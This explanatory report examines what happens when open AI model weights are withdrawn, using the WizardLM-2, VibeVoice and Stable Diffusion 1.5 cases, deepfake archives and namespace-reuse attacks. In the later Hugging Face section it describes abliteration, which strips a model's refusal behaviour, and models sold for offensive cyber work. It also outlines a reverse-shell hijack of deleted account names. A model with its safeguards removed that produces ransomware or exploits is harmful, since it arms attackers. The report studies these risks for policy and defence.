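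Apart from any effect on toxicity, fine-tuning can make a model more useful for harmful tasks. A base model is hard to direct, but WizardLM had trained its version to do what users asked, which would help somebody who wanted fifty variations on a threatening letter or a convincing phishing email. Vijil's classifier checked for abusive language and could have missed a polite phishing email. According to The Information, the board was supposed to test for harmful tasks, which is closer to the danger that fine-tuning adds. But WizardLM-2 had only a brief head start, because, as OctoAI noted, Mistral released its own instruction-tuned version of the 8x22B model that same week.

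If WizardLM-2 had passed Microsoft's test, the public would have received the same weights somewhat later. Microsoft would have kept control of the official page and could have posted the results and any warnings there. If the model had failed, the researchers could have retrained it, as the Phi-3 team did, or kept it to themselves, but neither option remained by 16 April.

OctoAI's figures suggest that the largest model was more likely to pass a test for plain toxicity than to fail it. OctoAI did not test the 7B model, the version that an ordinary laptop can run, and Microsoft has not published a toxicity score for it.

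## What happened to weights withdrawn after misuse or tainted training data came to light?

Runway and Microsoft each withdrew a model after evidence of harm emerged, whereas nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 had done any harm when Microsoft pulled it. Runway, a New York company, deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, eight months after a researcher reported finding pictures of child sexual abuse in its training data. Microsoft disabled its speech model VibeVoice in September 2025 after finding that people were misusing it. Both models remained in use. A single mirror of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still getting more than two million downloads a month in late 2025, and Microsoft left the smaller of its two VibeVoice models up for download.

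### Ten days of VibeVoice

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. The model turns a written script into a recording of people talking, such as a podcast, with up to four speakers and up to 90 minutes of speech, according to *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's page on the code-hosting site GitHub. The smaller version, VibeVoice-1.5B, could produce the full 90 minutes. The larger version, VibeVoice-Large, also known as VibeVoice-7B, followed a day later. Its speech was more stable, but it could produce only about 45 minutes.

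The long recordings depend on heavy compression. A component called the acoustic tokenizer reduces audio from 24,000 samples per second to 7.5 units per second. At that rate, 90 minutes of speech comes to about 40,500 units, and the smaller model can handle about 64,000 at once. A language model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family follows the script and tracks who is speaking, and another component fills in the fine detail of the sound.

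The tokenizer can also compress a recording of a real person's voice, so if a user supplies a clip along with the script, VibeVoice reads the script in that voice. Microsoft's model card, the description that goes with the weights, prohibited imitating anyone without their recorded consent and listed ransom, social engineering and getting past voice authentication among the forbidden purposes. The text survives in *VibeVoice 7B*, a copy of the larger model that the Hugging Face user LeeAeron uploaded later.

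Microsoft's *VibeVoice 1.5B*, the card for the smaller model, also describes three precautions. Microsoft had added a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark to every generated recording, and it logged requests in scrambled form to look for patterns of abuse. The logging could only have worked on a service that Microsoft or a partner ran.

On 4 September a group of volunteers, vibevoice-community (2025), backed up the project because, they wrote, Microsoft had removed it. The GitHub page came back the next day with a notice in place of the code, stating that Microsoft had "discovered instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

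Microsoft did not describe those uses. In a copy of its later documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, the section on installing and using the model says only "Disabled due to widespread misuse." That is a stronger claim than "instances", but Microsoft published no numbers or examples to support either. Voice cloning seems the most likely misuse. Microsoft's next speech generator offers some support for this, because the company took out the parts that users would need to clone a voice, but it has never confirmed that cloning was the reason for the earlier removal.

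### What Microsoft removed and what it left

Microsoft's notice covered the code on GitHub. The weights were on Hugging Face, and there the company treated its two models differently.

| Part of VibeVoice | What Microsoft did | Where people could still get it |
|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice-1.5B weights (5.4 GB) | Left them up | Microsoft's own Hugging Face page |
| VibeVoice-Large weights (17.6 GB) | Removed them | Mirrors on Hugging Face |
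| Code for generating speech | Removed it from GitHub | The vibevoice-community fork |
| Online demo | Disabled it | Demo software in the same fork |
| Technical report | Left it up | Microsoft's own pages |

The fork, a copy of the project that other people went on to develop separately, kept the code needed to run the weights. After the original code was removed, one user opened a discussion on Microsoft's Hugging Face model page titled "The github repo is deleted". Another complained that Transformers, a popular software library for running AI models, did not recognise VibeVoice's design. Removing the code hindered people who arrived late, but only until they found the fork.

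The weights of the smaller model, Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B*, never changed. An August 2026 copy shows the same three files that the company had uploaded a year before. They can also clone voices, so anyone who combined Microsoft's own weights with the fork's code had a working voice cloner.

Microsoft has not explained why it removed one model and kept the other. The larger one would probably serve an impersonator slightly better. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a mirror of the whole model family, rates its rhythm and speaker consistency as marginally better than the smaller model's. That is a weak reason to treat only the larger model as too dangerous to distribute. Microsoft's documentation still advised users to choose the Large model for Chinese speech while marking its weights as "Disabled".

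### From a promise to a plain removal

In the first version of its GitHub notice, Microsoft wrote that it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Another GitHub user's copy of the page has this wording alongside news from 9 December 2025, so Microsoft seems to have kept it for at least three months. By February 2026, Microsoft (2025) had changed the sentence to say that it had removed the speech-generation code from the repository, with no mention of bringing it back.

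The new wording kept the old date, 5 September 2025, so someone who reads only the current page would think that Microsoft had announced a permanent removal from the start.

Microsoft gave no reason for the change, but it could hardly have met the original condition because other people already had the code and both sets of weights. The second version is more realistic, though giving it its own date would have been more honest.

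### What other people did with the copies

Accounts of when Microsoft removed the Large model differ by a day. AEmotion Studio traces its copy to a user called aoi-ot, who uploaded it on 4 September, which it says was the day before the removal. The volunteers behind the fork say Microsoft's repository and models were already gone by the 4th. aoi-ot may have happened to upload the model just before it was removed, but more likely uploaded a saved copy afterwards. In both accounts, a public mirror was online within about a day of the removal.

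The fork's volunteers soon added software, which they labelled experimental, for fine-tuning VibeVoice to a new language or a particular voice. Microsoft's release had not included such software. Their demo also has voice cloning on by default, though users can turn it off.

Others wanted to keep their own software working. *VibeVoice ComfyUI* is an add-on for ComfyUI, a program for connecting AI models into larger workflows. Its developer added Microsoft's deleted code to it as a "preservation copy" and changed only how the files refer to one another. LeeAeron took the Large model's weights from ModelScope, where they appeared under Microsoft's name, and put them back on Hugging Face. On the page, LeeAeron cites the MIT licence, under which Microsoft had released the model, and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a copyright complaint. That copy was downloaded only 64 times in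 a month.

AEmotion Studio tells users that Microsoft's precautions, including request logging, are part of the weights and so remain in the mirror. Logging cannot be part of the weights, because it has to happen in software that somebody operates.

Volunteers have also made the withdrawn model, VibeVoice-Large, easier to use since Microsoft stopped supporting it. In August 2026, Bezzam's version, *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, worked with the Transformers library, which had not recognised VibeVoice a year earlier. Its instructions include ready-made code for cloning a voice from a recording and for training the model further. Another developer, gafiatulin, compressed the same model for Apple computers in *VibeVoice CoreAI*.

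### A successor with fixed voices

On 3 December 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, a smaller speech generator that starts producing audio about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. Microsoft ran a set of chosen voices through the model in advance and published the stored results, each a file of a few megabytes. AEmotion Studio counts 25 of them. Users could not supply their own voices and had to ask Microsoft's team if they wanted a different one.

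Microsoft said it used fixed voices to limit deepfakes and make the model respond faster. *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*, the new model's card, says that to limit deepfakes, the company removed the acoustic tokenizer so that users could not create voice files themselves. The half of the tokenizer that turns numbers back into sound has to remain for the model to produce speech. The card promises the same spoken disclaimer and hidden watermark as before, but no longer mentions logging requests.

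Leaving out a part that the model needs for cloning voices is a better safeguard than forbidding impersonation in the model card, because users who ignore the rule still lack that part. The volunteers who maintain the fork added support for the Realtime model within a day, and they too told users that it could not clone voices.

But the new model has a single speaker and produces about ten minutes of audio, so it cannot replace the old ones for the long conversations that VibeVoice was built to make. Its card refers people who need several speakers to the other VibeVoice models, and one copy of the card links to the Large model's deleted page.

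A July 2026 copy of Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection shows 649,000 downloads for the Realtime model and 35,100 for VibeVoice-1.5B, both on Microsoft's own account. Most people who go to Microsoft for a speech generator therefore get the one with fixed voices. That probably prevents some casual misuse, since curious people will often take the newest version. But someone who wants to imitate a relative's voice on the telephone has good reason to choose the older 1.5B model, which Microsoft still offers.

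### A dispute over who could release Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion makes images from written descriptions. It grew out of research by Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich. Another company, Stability AI, paid for the computing power to train it. In October 2022 Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face, and Stability AI almost immediately asked the site to take it down.

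Hugging Face employee julien-c made Stability AI's request public in the thread *Legal issue(s)*. Stability AI had described the release as a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face did not know what Stability AI and Runway had agreed, so it marked the model as disputed and asked both to explain themselves there. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the matter.

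Stability AI gave Hugging Face only one reason, intellectual property. Several people in the thread suspected that the company had also been holding version 1.5 back to make it harder to produce sexual images, under pressure from Anna Eshoo, a US congresswoman from California. One of them argued that this was pointless because version 1.4 was already public and users had quickly learned to switch off its filter.

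If Stability AI had persisted, Hugging Face might have removed the model within hours or days of its release. Some people would already have had copies, but far fewer programs would have relied on it. As far as the thread shows, nobody in the dispute brought up the contents of the training data.

### Abuse images in the training data

By mid-2023, good evidence showed that offenders were using open image generators to make child sexual abuse material. In June, researchers at Stanford University and the child-safety organisation Thorn reported that some offenders were fine-tuning the models on real abuse images to produce new pictures of particular victims. In October, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, published a study of more than 11,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. It judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator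 Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes both studies.

On 20 December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) showed that there was also a problem with child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the training data. David Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of online services, examined LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion links to online images with their captions. Developers had used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion models.

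Thiel compared the images with databases of known abuse material. Cryptographic hashing calculates a short code from a file and finds only exact duplicates. PhotoDNA, which he also used, produces a code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture. To find images missing from the databases, he looked for pictures that resembled the confirmed ones and used software that classifies images by content. Outside organisations then checked these candidates.

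He found many hundreds of known abuse images, and the outside checks confirmed many more. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) put the total at over 1,000, while 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* gave 3,226. 404 Media's figure counts suspected images, which probably explains most of the difference.

Even the higher figure is less than one in a million of the dataset's entries. The study shows the images were in LAION-5B, but it can't show how much they contributed to what Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce. A model trained on ordinary photographs of children and adult pornography may be able to combine the two, and offenders who fine-tune a model use abuse images of their own. But Axios noted that a small number of such images may be enough to help a model create many new ones.

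IEEE Spectrum's article argued that any use of a model trained on these pictures, even to make something harmless, victimises the children in them again. On that view, the case for withdrawing the model does not depend on how much the model learned from each picture.

The discovery also contradicted what users had been told. In *Legal issue(s)*, a separate Hugging Face thread, Champandard quoted the demo page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 as saying that the training images came from the internet without curation, except for "the removal of illegal content". That claim relied on a check that missed hundreds of images already in the databases of known abuse material.

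### The call to stop distributing the models

Thiel's report recommended that anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B delete it or work with an intermediary to clean it, PBS reported. The other main proposal was to make an older version of Stable Diffusion disappear from all but the darkest parts of the internet. "Legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download," Thiel said in the same news agency report, published by Fortune (2023). He thought this was especially important for versions that people often used to make abusive images and that had no safeguards against it.

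Thiel wanted the model to become hard to find, so that getting it would take some effort and a willingness to visit disreputable sites. He did not claim that anyone could recall the copies people already had. He criticised Civitai, a platform popular with people who make AI-generated pornography, for having too few protections. He also wanted Hugging Face to provide better ways of reporting and removing links to abuse images. Hugging Face replied that it regularly worked with regulators and child-safety groups to remove abusive material.

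LAION, the nonprofit organisation behind the dataset, took it offline at once. Eight months later it published a cleaned version, with more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images removed. Stanford and anti-abuse organisations in Canada and Britain had helped it identify the links. Thiel praised the improvement but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Cleaning a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. A picture's influence on a model is spread across the weights, so there is no single entry to delete, as there was in LAION's index.

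### Runway's "planned deprecation"

Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Runway's Hugging Face page throughout those eight months. In August 2024 it was the most popular image generator on the site, with over six million downloads in a month, according to a count IEEE Spectrum attributes to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute. Runway deleted the model on 29 August.

The next day Runway called this "a planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". Software companies do retire old projects this way, and a 2022 model was old by then. The company did not mention abuse images or the Stanford report.

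David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, suspected a different reason. He had asked Runway only days earlier why the model was still available, and he and his co-author wrote in the IEEE Spectrum article that the removal had come "seemingly in response to our questions". Runway did not reply to them. A Hugging Face spokesperson told them that the company had not removed the model and referred them to Runway. Harris also pointed to the arrest that same week of Pavel Durov, head of the messaging service Telegram, in a French investigation that partly concerned abuse material. He told ABC News that the arrest showed founders could be held personally responsible for their platforms.

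The timing makes Harris's explanation plausible but proves little on its own, because Runway could have planned the deletion before it received the email. Runway's account is incomplete at best. It explains why the company might have stopped maintaining the model, but not why it would delete a file that was still being downloaded six million times a month. Leaving the model up with a warning that it was unmaintained would have been easier for its users.

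In 2022 Stability AI had claimed version 1.5 as its own property. In 2024 its spokesperson emphasised that the company had neither released nor maintained the model, and said that it had filtered the training data for its later models.

### Mirrors and a missing address

Many programs had the model's Hugging Face address written into their code and downloaded the weights from it when needed. After Runway's deletion, that address returned an error. One user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, hit the error while trying to train a personalised version through Automatic1111, a popular program for running Stable Diffusion. They assumed there was a problem with accepting the licence and asked Hugging Face to reset it. Another user explained that the repository was gone and gave the address of a mirror with the same contents.

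People who used ControlNet, an add-on that lets users control an image's composition, had the same problem because it also needs the base model. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned them that the usual address had stopped working. They could generally fix this by changing one line, which was a nuisance for people who had depended on the official page.

The mirror that aki0327 learned about belongs to the account SD v1.5 community, which describes its contents as "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". The account last updated the main model on 7 September 2024, nine days after the deletion. In November 2025 its page showed 2.36 million downloads for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and another 476,000 for a related model that fills in missing parts of an image. If the first figure covers a month, as Hugging Face download figures normally do, the mirror was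 getting about 40% as many downloads as Runway's page had before the deletion. The rest may have gone to other copies or to newer models.

ComfyUI's developers keep another copy. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes one of its files as "the exact original hash-identical model as uploaded by RunwayML", meaning that it produces the same cryptographic code as Runway's file and so matches it bit for bit. Thiel had compared such codes to find exact copies of known abuse images. Comfy-Org says it preserves the model for technical reasons, such as testing software with older models, and points out that it is several generations out of date. It also offers the same model in a smaller format.

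The mirrors have been copied too. ZXC172 reproduced Comfy-Org's archive and its description in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, and that copy was still online in July 2026. flishh offers another copy in *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* and repeats Runway's explanation for the deletion, telling visitors that Runway's repository is "now deprecated".

Civitai kept hosting the original model and hundreds of derivatives after August 2024. Its spokesperson told Harris and his co-author that the company did not know what data Runway had trained the model on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. By then, the Internet Watch Foundation and Stanford had published evidence that offenders misused open image generators, and Stanford had named an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images.

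Three months after the deletion, Partnership on AI (2024) published a case study on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and child abuse, which stated that abuse material "was, and still is" being made with the model. According to the study, this model was chosen because there was still an opportunity to prevent further misuse of it and its derivatives.

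## Why do copies survive, and what does removal by a hosting platform achieve?

Copies survive because each download is a complete working model, and any user who has one can put it back online. A hosting platform can delete only the copies on its own servers. Deletion makes a model harder to find and breaks programs that fetch it by address, as users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 discovered, but it rarely stops people who are determined to get the model. Hugging Face has also been inconsistent in finding and deleting models that break its rules.

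### The path of a copy

Most copies are made when someone runs a line of code that names a model on a hub. The software downloads the files and saves them in a cache, a folder on the user's disk, so that it doesn't have to download them again. Many people never look inside that folder. If the developer later deletes the repository, the cached files stay on the user's disk and still work.

Companies also keep copies on purpose. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) advise companies to check important models for malicious code and then copy them to storage they control. The two work for Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and worry that somebody might tamper with the original. The developer can't withdraw copies made this way.

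Other platforms also distribute the models. Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, offers thousands of models from Hugging Face, and Microsoft's cloud catalogue includes many too. Saraf and Balassiano found models in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues that customers could still select, although the models' authors had already deleted their Hugging Face accounts.

Changes can be slow to spread even between two pages of the same project. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) studied 325 families of language models with code on GitHub and weights on Hugging Face. Changes on GitHub took 15.82 days on average to appear on Hugging Face, and some never did. The study compared only the timing of activity on the two sites and did not check whether the same change appeared on both, so the true delay may be longer. Someone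 outside the project who runs a mirror has even less reason to keep up with the developer's corrections or warnings.

Other users compress the model, merge it with other models or train it further. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, and *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions without their safeguards have appeared since. Each version has its own files and address, so it stays online if the original is removed. Companies may then sell access to the original or a derivative, as several did with WizardLM-2, which lets customers use a withdrawn model without downloading it.

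*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's download records, covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. That averages about 2,600 downloads per model, though popular models get far more and most get far fewer.

### How long does a download take?

A developer might delete a model before anyone has downloaded a full copy. The time available depends on the size of the files and the speed of the downloader's connection.

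The largest WizardLM-2 model has 141 billion parameters, which take up 282 gigabytes at two bytes each. Downloading it at 1 gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte) per second takes about 38 minutes. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes and downloads in a little under two minutes at the same speed.

| Model | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
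|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 billion parameters, two bytes each | 282 GB | 6 hours 16 minutes | 38 minutes | 4 minutes |
| The same model at four bits each | 70.5 GB | 94 minutes | 9 minutes | 56 seconds |
| 7 billion parameters, two bytes each | 14 GB | 19 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 seconds |
| The same model at four bits each | 3.5 GB | 5 minutes | 28 seconds | 3 seconds |

These times assume that the connection runs at full speed, which it often doesn't. They are still short compared with the time a company needs to notice a mistake, agree on what to do and find someone with access to the repository. A partial download isn't a working model, so deleting a very large model within half an hour could keep it from most home users. A deletion that fast would probably still come too late for a small model, or for anyone downloading to a rented machine in a data centre.

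### The chance that nobody republishes

Suppose that 500 people finish downloading a model before its developer deletes it, and that each of them has a 1% chance of putting it back online. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times:

0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7%.

If 500 people download a model and each has a 1% chance of republishing it, five will do so on average, and one is enough to keep the model available. At that rate, a mirror becomes more likely than not after 69 downloads. If the chance were 0.1% each, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 500 republished it. These figures are illustrative, since the real chance for any given model is unknown.

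The weakest assumption is that people decide independently, since their decisions depend partly on the model. If half of all withdrawn models are so dull that nobody would republish them, and each downloader of a model in the other half has a 2% chance of doing so, the average is still 1%, but the chance that a randomly chosen model gets no mirror rises from 0.7% to about 50%. A developer withdrawing a model that people want can't count on that 50%, because nearly all the models in the second half would be mirrored.

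News of a withdrawal can also prompt people to copy a model they would never have bothered to copy had it stayed available. This happened with WizardLM-2, whose deletion attracted extra interest. Advance notice has a similar effect because people then know when to start downloading.

Everyone who downloads the model from a mirror can republish it too. By the time a platform removes a mirror that has been up for a month, a new group of people has copies.

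### Recognising a copy

A platform has to recognise copies before it can remove them. The method that needs the least computation is to compare cryptographic hashes, as Thiel did to find known abuse images. SHA-256, a common type, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Identical files produce the same number, and the chance that two different files share one is negligible. A platform could keep a list of hashes for the models it has deleted and check every upload against it, even if the uploader has renamed the file.

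Changing a single weight out of 7 billion gives a model file a completely different hash. Someone who compresses a model to run it on a laptop, or saves the same weights in another file format, changes the hash without trying to hide anything. Anyone who does want to hide a copy can make a change too small to affect the model's answers.

A provenance test can show that one model descends from another even when their hashes differ. If the platform has both sets of weights, it can measure how closely they match. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if they share a design. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, and compression mainly rounds it. A weight of 0.0731 might become 0.0729 after fine-tuning, or 0.07 after compression. Either change gives the file a new hash, but comparing billions of weights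 would leave little doubt that the models were related.

If the suspected copy runs on someone else's server, an investigator can only send it prompts and compare its answers with the original's. Close agreement on many unusual prompts suggests a common origin. This evidence is weaker than a comparison of the weights, because two models may also answer alike if they were trained on the same text or if one was trained on the other's answers.

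Provenance tests take more work than comparing hashes. The platform has to compare gigabytes of numbers for each pair of models and decide how much similarity counts as a match. A person hiding a copy can also reorder the units inside a neural network, which leaves its outputs unchanged but defeats a simple comparison of weights in the same positions. More thorough tests can allow for this, but they take still more work. A positive result shows only where a model came from. Most derivatives of a popular model are harmless, so a moderator would still have to judge what each one is for.

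### From Civitai to Hugging Face

Civitai kept hosting Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway deleted it, but in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. Most of these models depicted female celebrities, and people were using them to make sexual images without consent. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, which 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

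Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models. Users were already organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and the announcement spurred them on. Some shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

The archivists had given their copies names such as "Test model", so a search on Hugging Face for a celebrity's name did not find them. They also built a separate website where a visitor could enter a model's old name, old Civitai address or SHA-256 hash and get a link to the copy.

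Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to find unaltered copies, despite their generic names. Civitai had a hash for each model, and the Zurich researchers had collected the hashes in a spreadsheet. 404 Media used that spreadsheet and the archivists' website to trace the files.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, says that nobody can carry out a "wholesale rollback" of every copy once the weights are public. But it also argues that removing a model from hubs creates "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", because downloads become harder to find. It cites one source for this claim and doesn't estimate how many people the barrier stops.

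The Civitai episode gives their claim some support. The copies that 404 Media found on Hugging Face were about a tenth of the models Civitai had deleted. Other copies may have been on private disks or other sites, and the archivists were still adding more. Someone who used to browse Civitai for a celebrity's name now had to know about the archive and where to find its index.

Removal may also help most when the person depicted is not famous. If only a dozen people have downloaded a model of a minor internet personality, and each has a 1% chance of republishing it, there is an 89% chance that nobody will. The batch software makes this less reassuring, because an archivist can use it to copy thousands of models without caring about any particular one.

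The archivists' index soon made the material easier to find again. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, published about a week after 404 Media's article, reported that the material was not difficult to find. Transformer's staff knew about the index from 404 Media's article, as could anyone else who had read it, and removal is less effective when more people know how to find the copies.

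### How Hugging Face applies its own rules

Hugging Face's response in July 2025 was slow and incomplete. The models that 404 Media had reported were still online more than a week later. Transformer then sent Hugging Face links to the models it had examined, and the company removed some but left others up, including a video model of an actress with a description that mentioned a film released when she was 15. It also did not ban the users who had uploaded most of the material. A spokesperson said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and invited people to report it.

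The two news organisations read Hugging Face's rules slightly differently. 404 Media pointed out that the rules did not explicitly forbid models of a real person's likeness, and that some such models might be used for satire. Transformer concluded that the models it had found broke the ban on sexual content created without consent. These views are compatible, because many of Transformer's examples had openly pornographic file names, which a moderator can easily recognise. A file called "Test model" is harder to judge unless the moderator checks its hash or runs it.

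Hugging Face has applied its rules unevenly elsewhere too. It removed several models that generated songs in the voice of Xi Jinping, China's president. A co-founder who removed one of them said that impersonation without consent broke the site's terms. But the company kept hosting models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

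By 2026 the debate had shifted to cyberattacks. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Transformer, 11 November), Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. One common tag, "abliterated", refers to a technique based on a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a language model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses a request. Removing that part makes the model much more willing to answer.

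Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work. The same creator still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts offered models also marketed for attacks. One creator claimed to have tested a GLM-5.3 derivative by having it produce working keyloggers, which record what a victim types, and ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

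The policy depends on what a model is designed for, and removing its safeguards does not by itself show that. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, a free tool for removing them, says that it simply "turns a model into an answering machine". People may want one for harmless reasons. A security researcher may be tired of refusals, for example, and a novelist may want a convincing villain. That argument is much less persuasive for a model advertised on its own page as able to produce ransomware.

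A stronger objection to takedowns is that they may achieve nothing, because anyone can download the ordinary GLM-5.3 and run Heretic on it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that there is a gap between that and offering finished models to everyone. He is right that some people would give up if they had to make the model themselves, though the number is unknown.

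The size of that gap matters more as models improve. In September 2026 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once the researchers removed its safety restrictions. Browser makers have usually issued fixes for flaws that are already public, like those in the exploit tests, so the 12% result doesn't mean that a novice with the model could break into any computer.

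A takedown can deter casual users only if the platform also removes close substitutes, because someone who finds that one model for attacks has gone will try the next search result. By that standard, Hugging Face's removal in October probably had little effect on access. It may have discouraged other creators from putting "offensive cyber" in a model's name, but leaving the phrase out would make such models harder for moderators to spot as well as harder for users to find. Consistent removal would be more likely to create the barrier that Bengio and colleagues describe, and Hugging Face already has the rule it would need to remove models that openly advertise attacks.

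### What happened to retracted datasets

Use of a model after its withdrawal is difficult to measure because a hub's download counter misses private copies and downloads from other sites. Withdrawn research datasets are easier to track, since scientists who use them usually say so in their papers.

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed 946 papers that cited three collections of images of people, or datasets and models derived from them. The creators of two of the collections had withdrawn them by June 2019. These were MS-Celeb-1M, a face-recognition dataset from Microsoft, and DukeMTMC, which consisted of footage from eight cameras on the Duke University campus. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) explains that the researchers used the Duke footage without the consent of the people filmed and distributed it openly in the United States,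 Europe and China.

MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC remained in use after they were withdrawn. Peng and colleagues sampled a fifth of the citing papers. Among the sampled papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawal, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives, so the totals for all citing papers from that year may be about five times as high. The researchers treat their counts as minimums because they had no systematic way to find every derivative, and most of their analysis left out use by companies and governments.

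They also found that MS-Celeb-1M was still available through a torrent site and the Internet Archive, and that 20 GitHub repositories still offered models trained on it. They could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, so that withdrawal had worked in a narrow sense. But two derived datasets containing its images were still online, and the sample included more uses of DukeMTMC than of MS-Celeb-1M. A platform that searched only for exact copies of DukeMTMC would have missed the versions that researchers were using.

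Peng and colleagues write that a retraction might reduce harm by making the data unavailable or by persuading people to stop using it. They found that the retractions of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC had largely failed to make the data unavailable, and that the creators had made the retractions less persuasive by not explaining themselves. Microsoft told the press that it had taken MS-Celeb-1M down "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking the rules on research with human subjects, but not through the dataset's official channels. Visitors to the DukeMTMC website got an error message, and the MS-Celeb-1M site contained only filler text.

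Model developers have made the same mistake. When Runway called the deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5 a planned deprecation, it gave people who depended on the model no ethical reason to stop using it. A notice describing the abuse images in the training data might have persuaded some companies and universities to change models, although it would not have deleted any copies.

There is weak evidence that use of retracted data declines over time. Peng and colleagues had found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using the dataset in a December 2022 search. But that search relied mainly on typing the dataset's name and "GitHub" into Google, which could easily miss a project that used a derivative under another name, so the lower count may partly reflect a less thorough search.

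The comparison with models is also imperfect because peer review only constrains people who want to publish. A journal or conference can refuse a paper that relies on retracted data, and Peng and colleagues recommend that organisers share responsibility for how researchers use datasets. A clear retraction notice can therefore influence researchers and respectable companies, but it is unlikely to affect the misuse that leads to many withdrawals, such as cloning a voice to commit fraud.

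### Who can claim a deleted account's name?

Withdrawing a model carelessly can expose people who still use it to attack. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the author's account name and the model's name. If the author deletes the model but keeps the account, programs that request the model get an error. If the author deletes the whole account, anyone can register its name. An attacker can then upload a model at the old address, and programs that still request that address will download the attacker's files.

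Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that lets customers run models from Hugging Face. They picked a model that Google still listed as verified although its author's account no longer existed. They registered the account name and uploaded a model of the same name containing a reverse shell, which is code that connects the victim's machine to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the isolated environment where it ran. A similar test on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry gave them initial access to a customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code after each demonstration.

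They also searched GitHub and found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that referred to Hugging Face names an attacker could claim. Withdrawn models make attractive targets because old programs may keep requesting them for years, so an attacker who controlled an address as popular as Runway's old page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would not need to persuade anyone to visit it.

Transferring a model to a new account can be riskier than deleting it. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so users may never notice the move. If the original author then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, requests to the old address go to the attacker's model instead, and users still see no error. A company that buys a smaller one and deletes its old accounts could unknowingly expose the smaller company's users to this attack.

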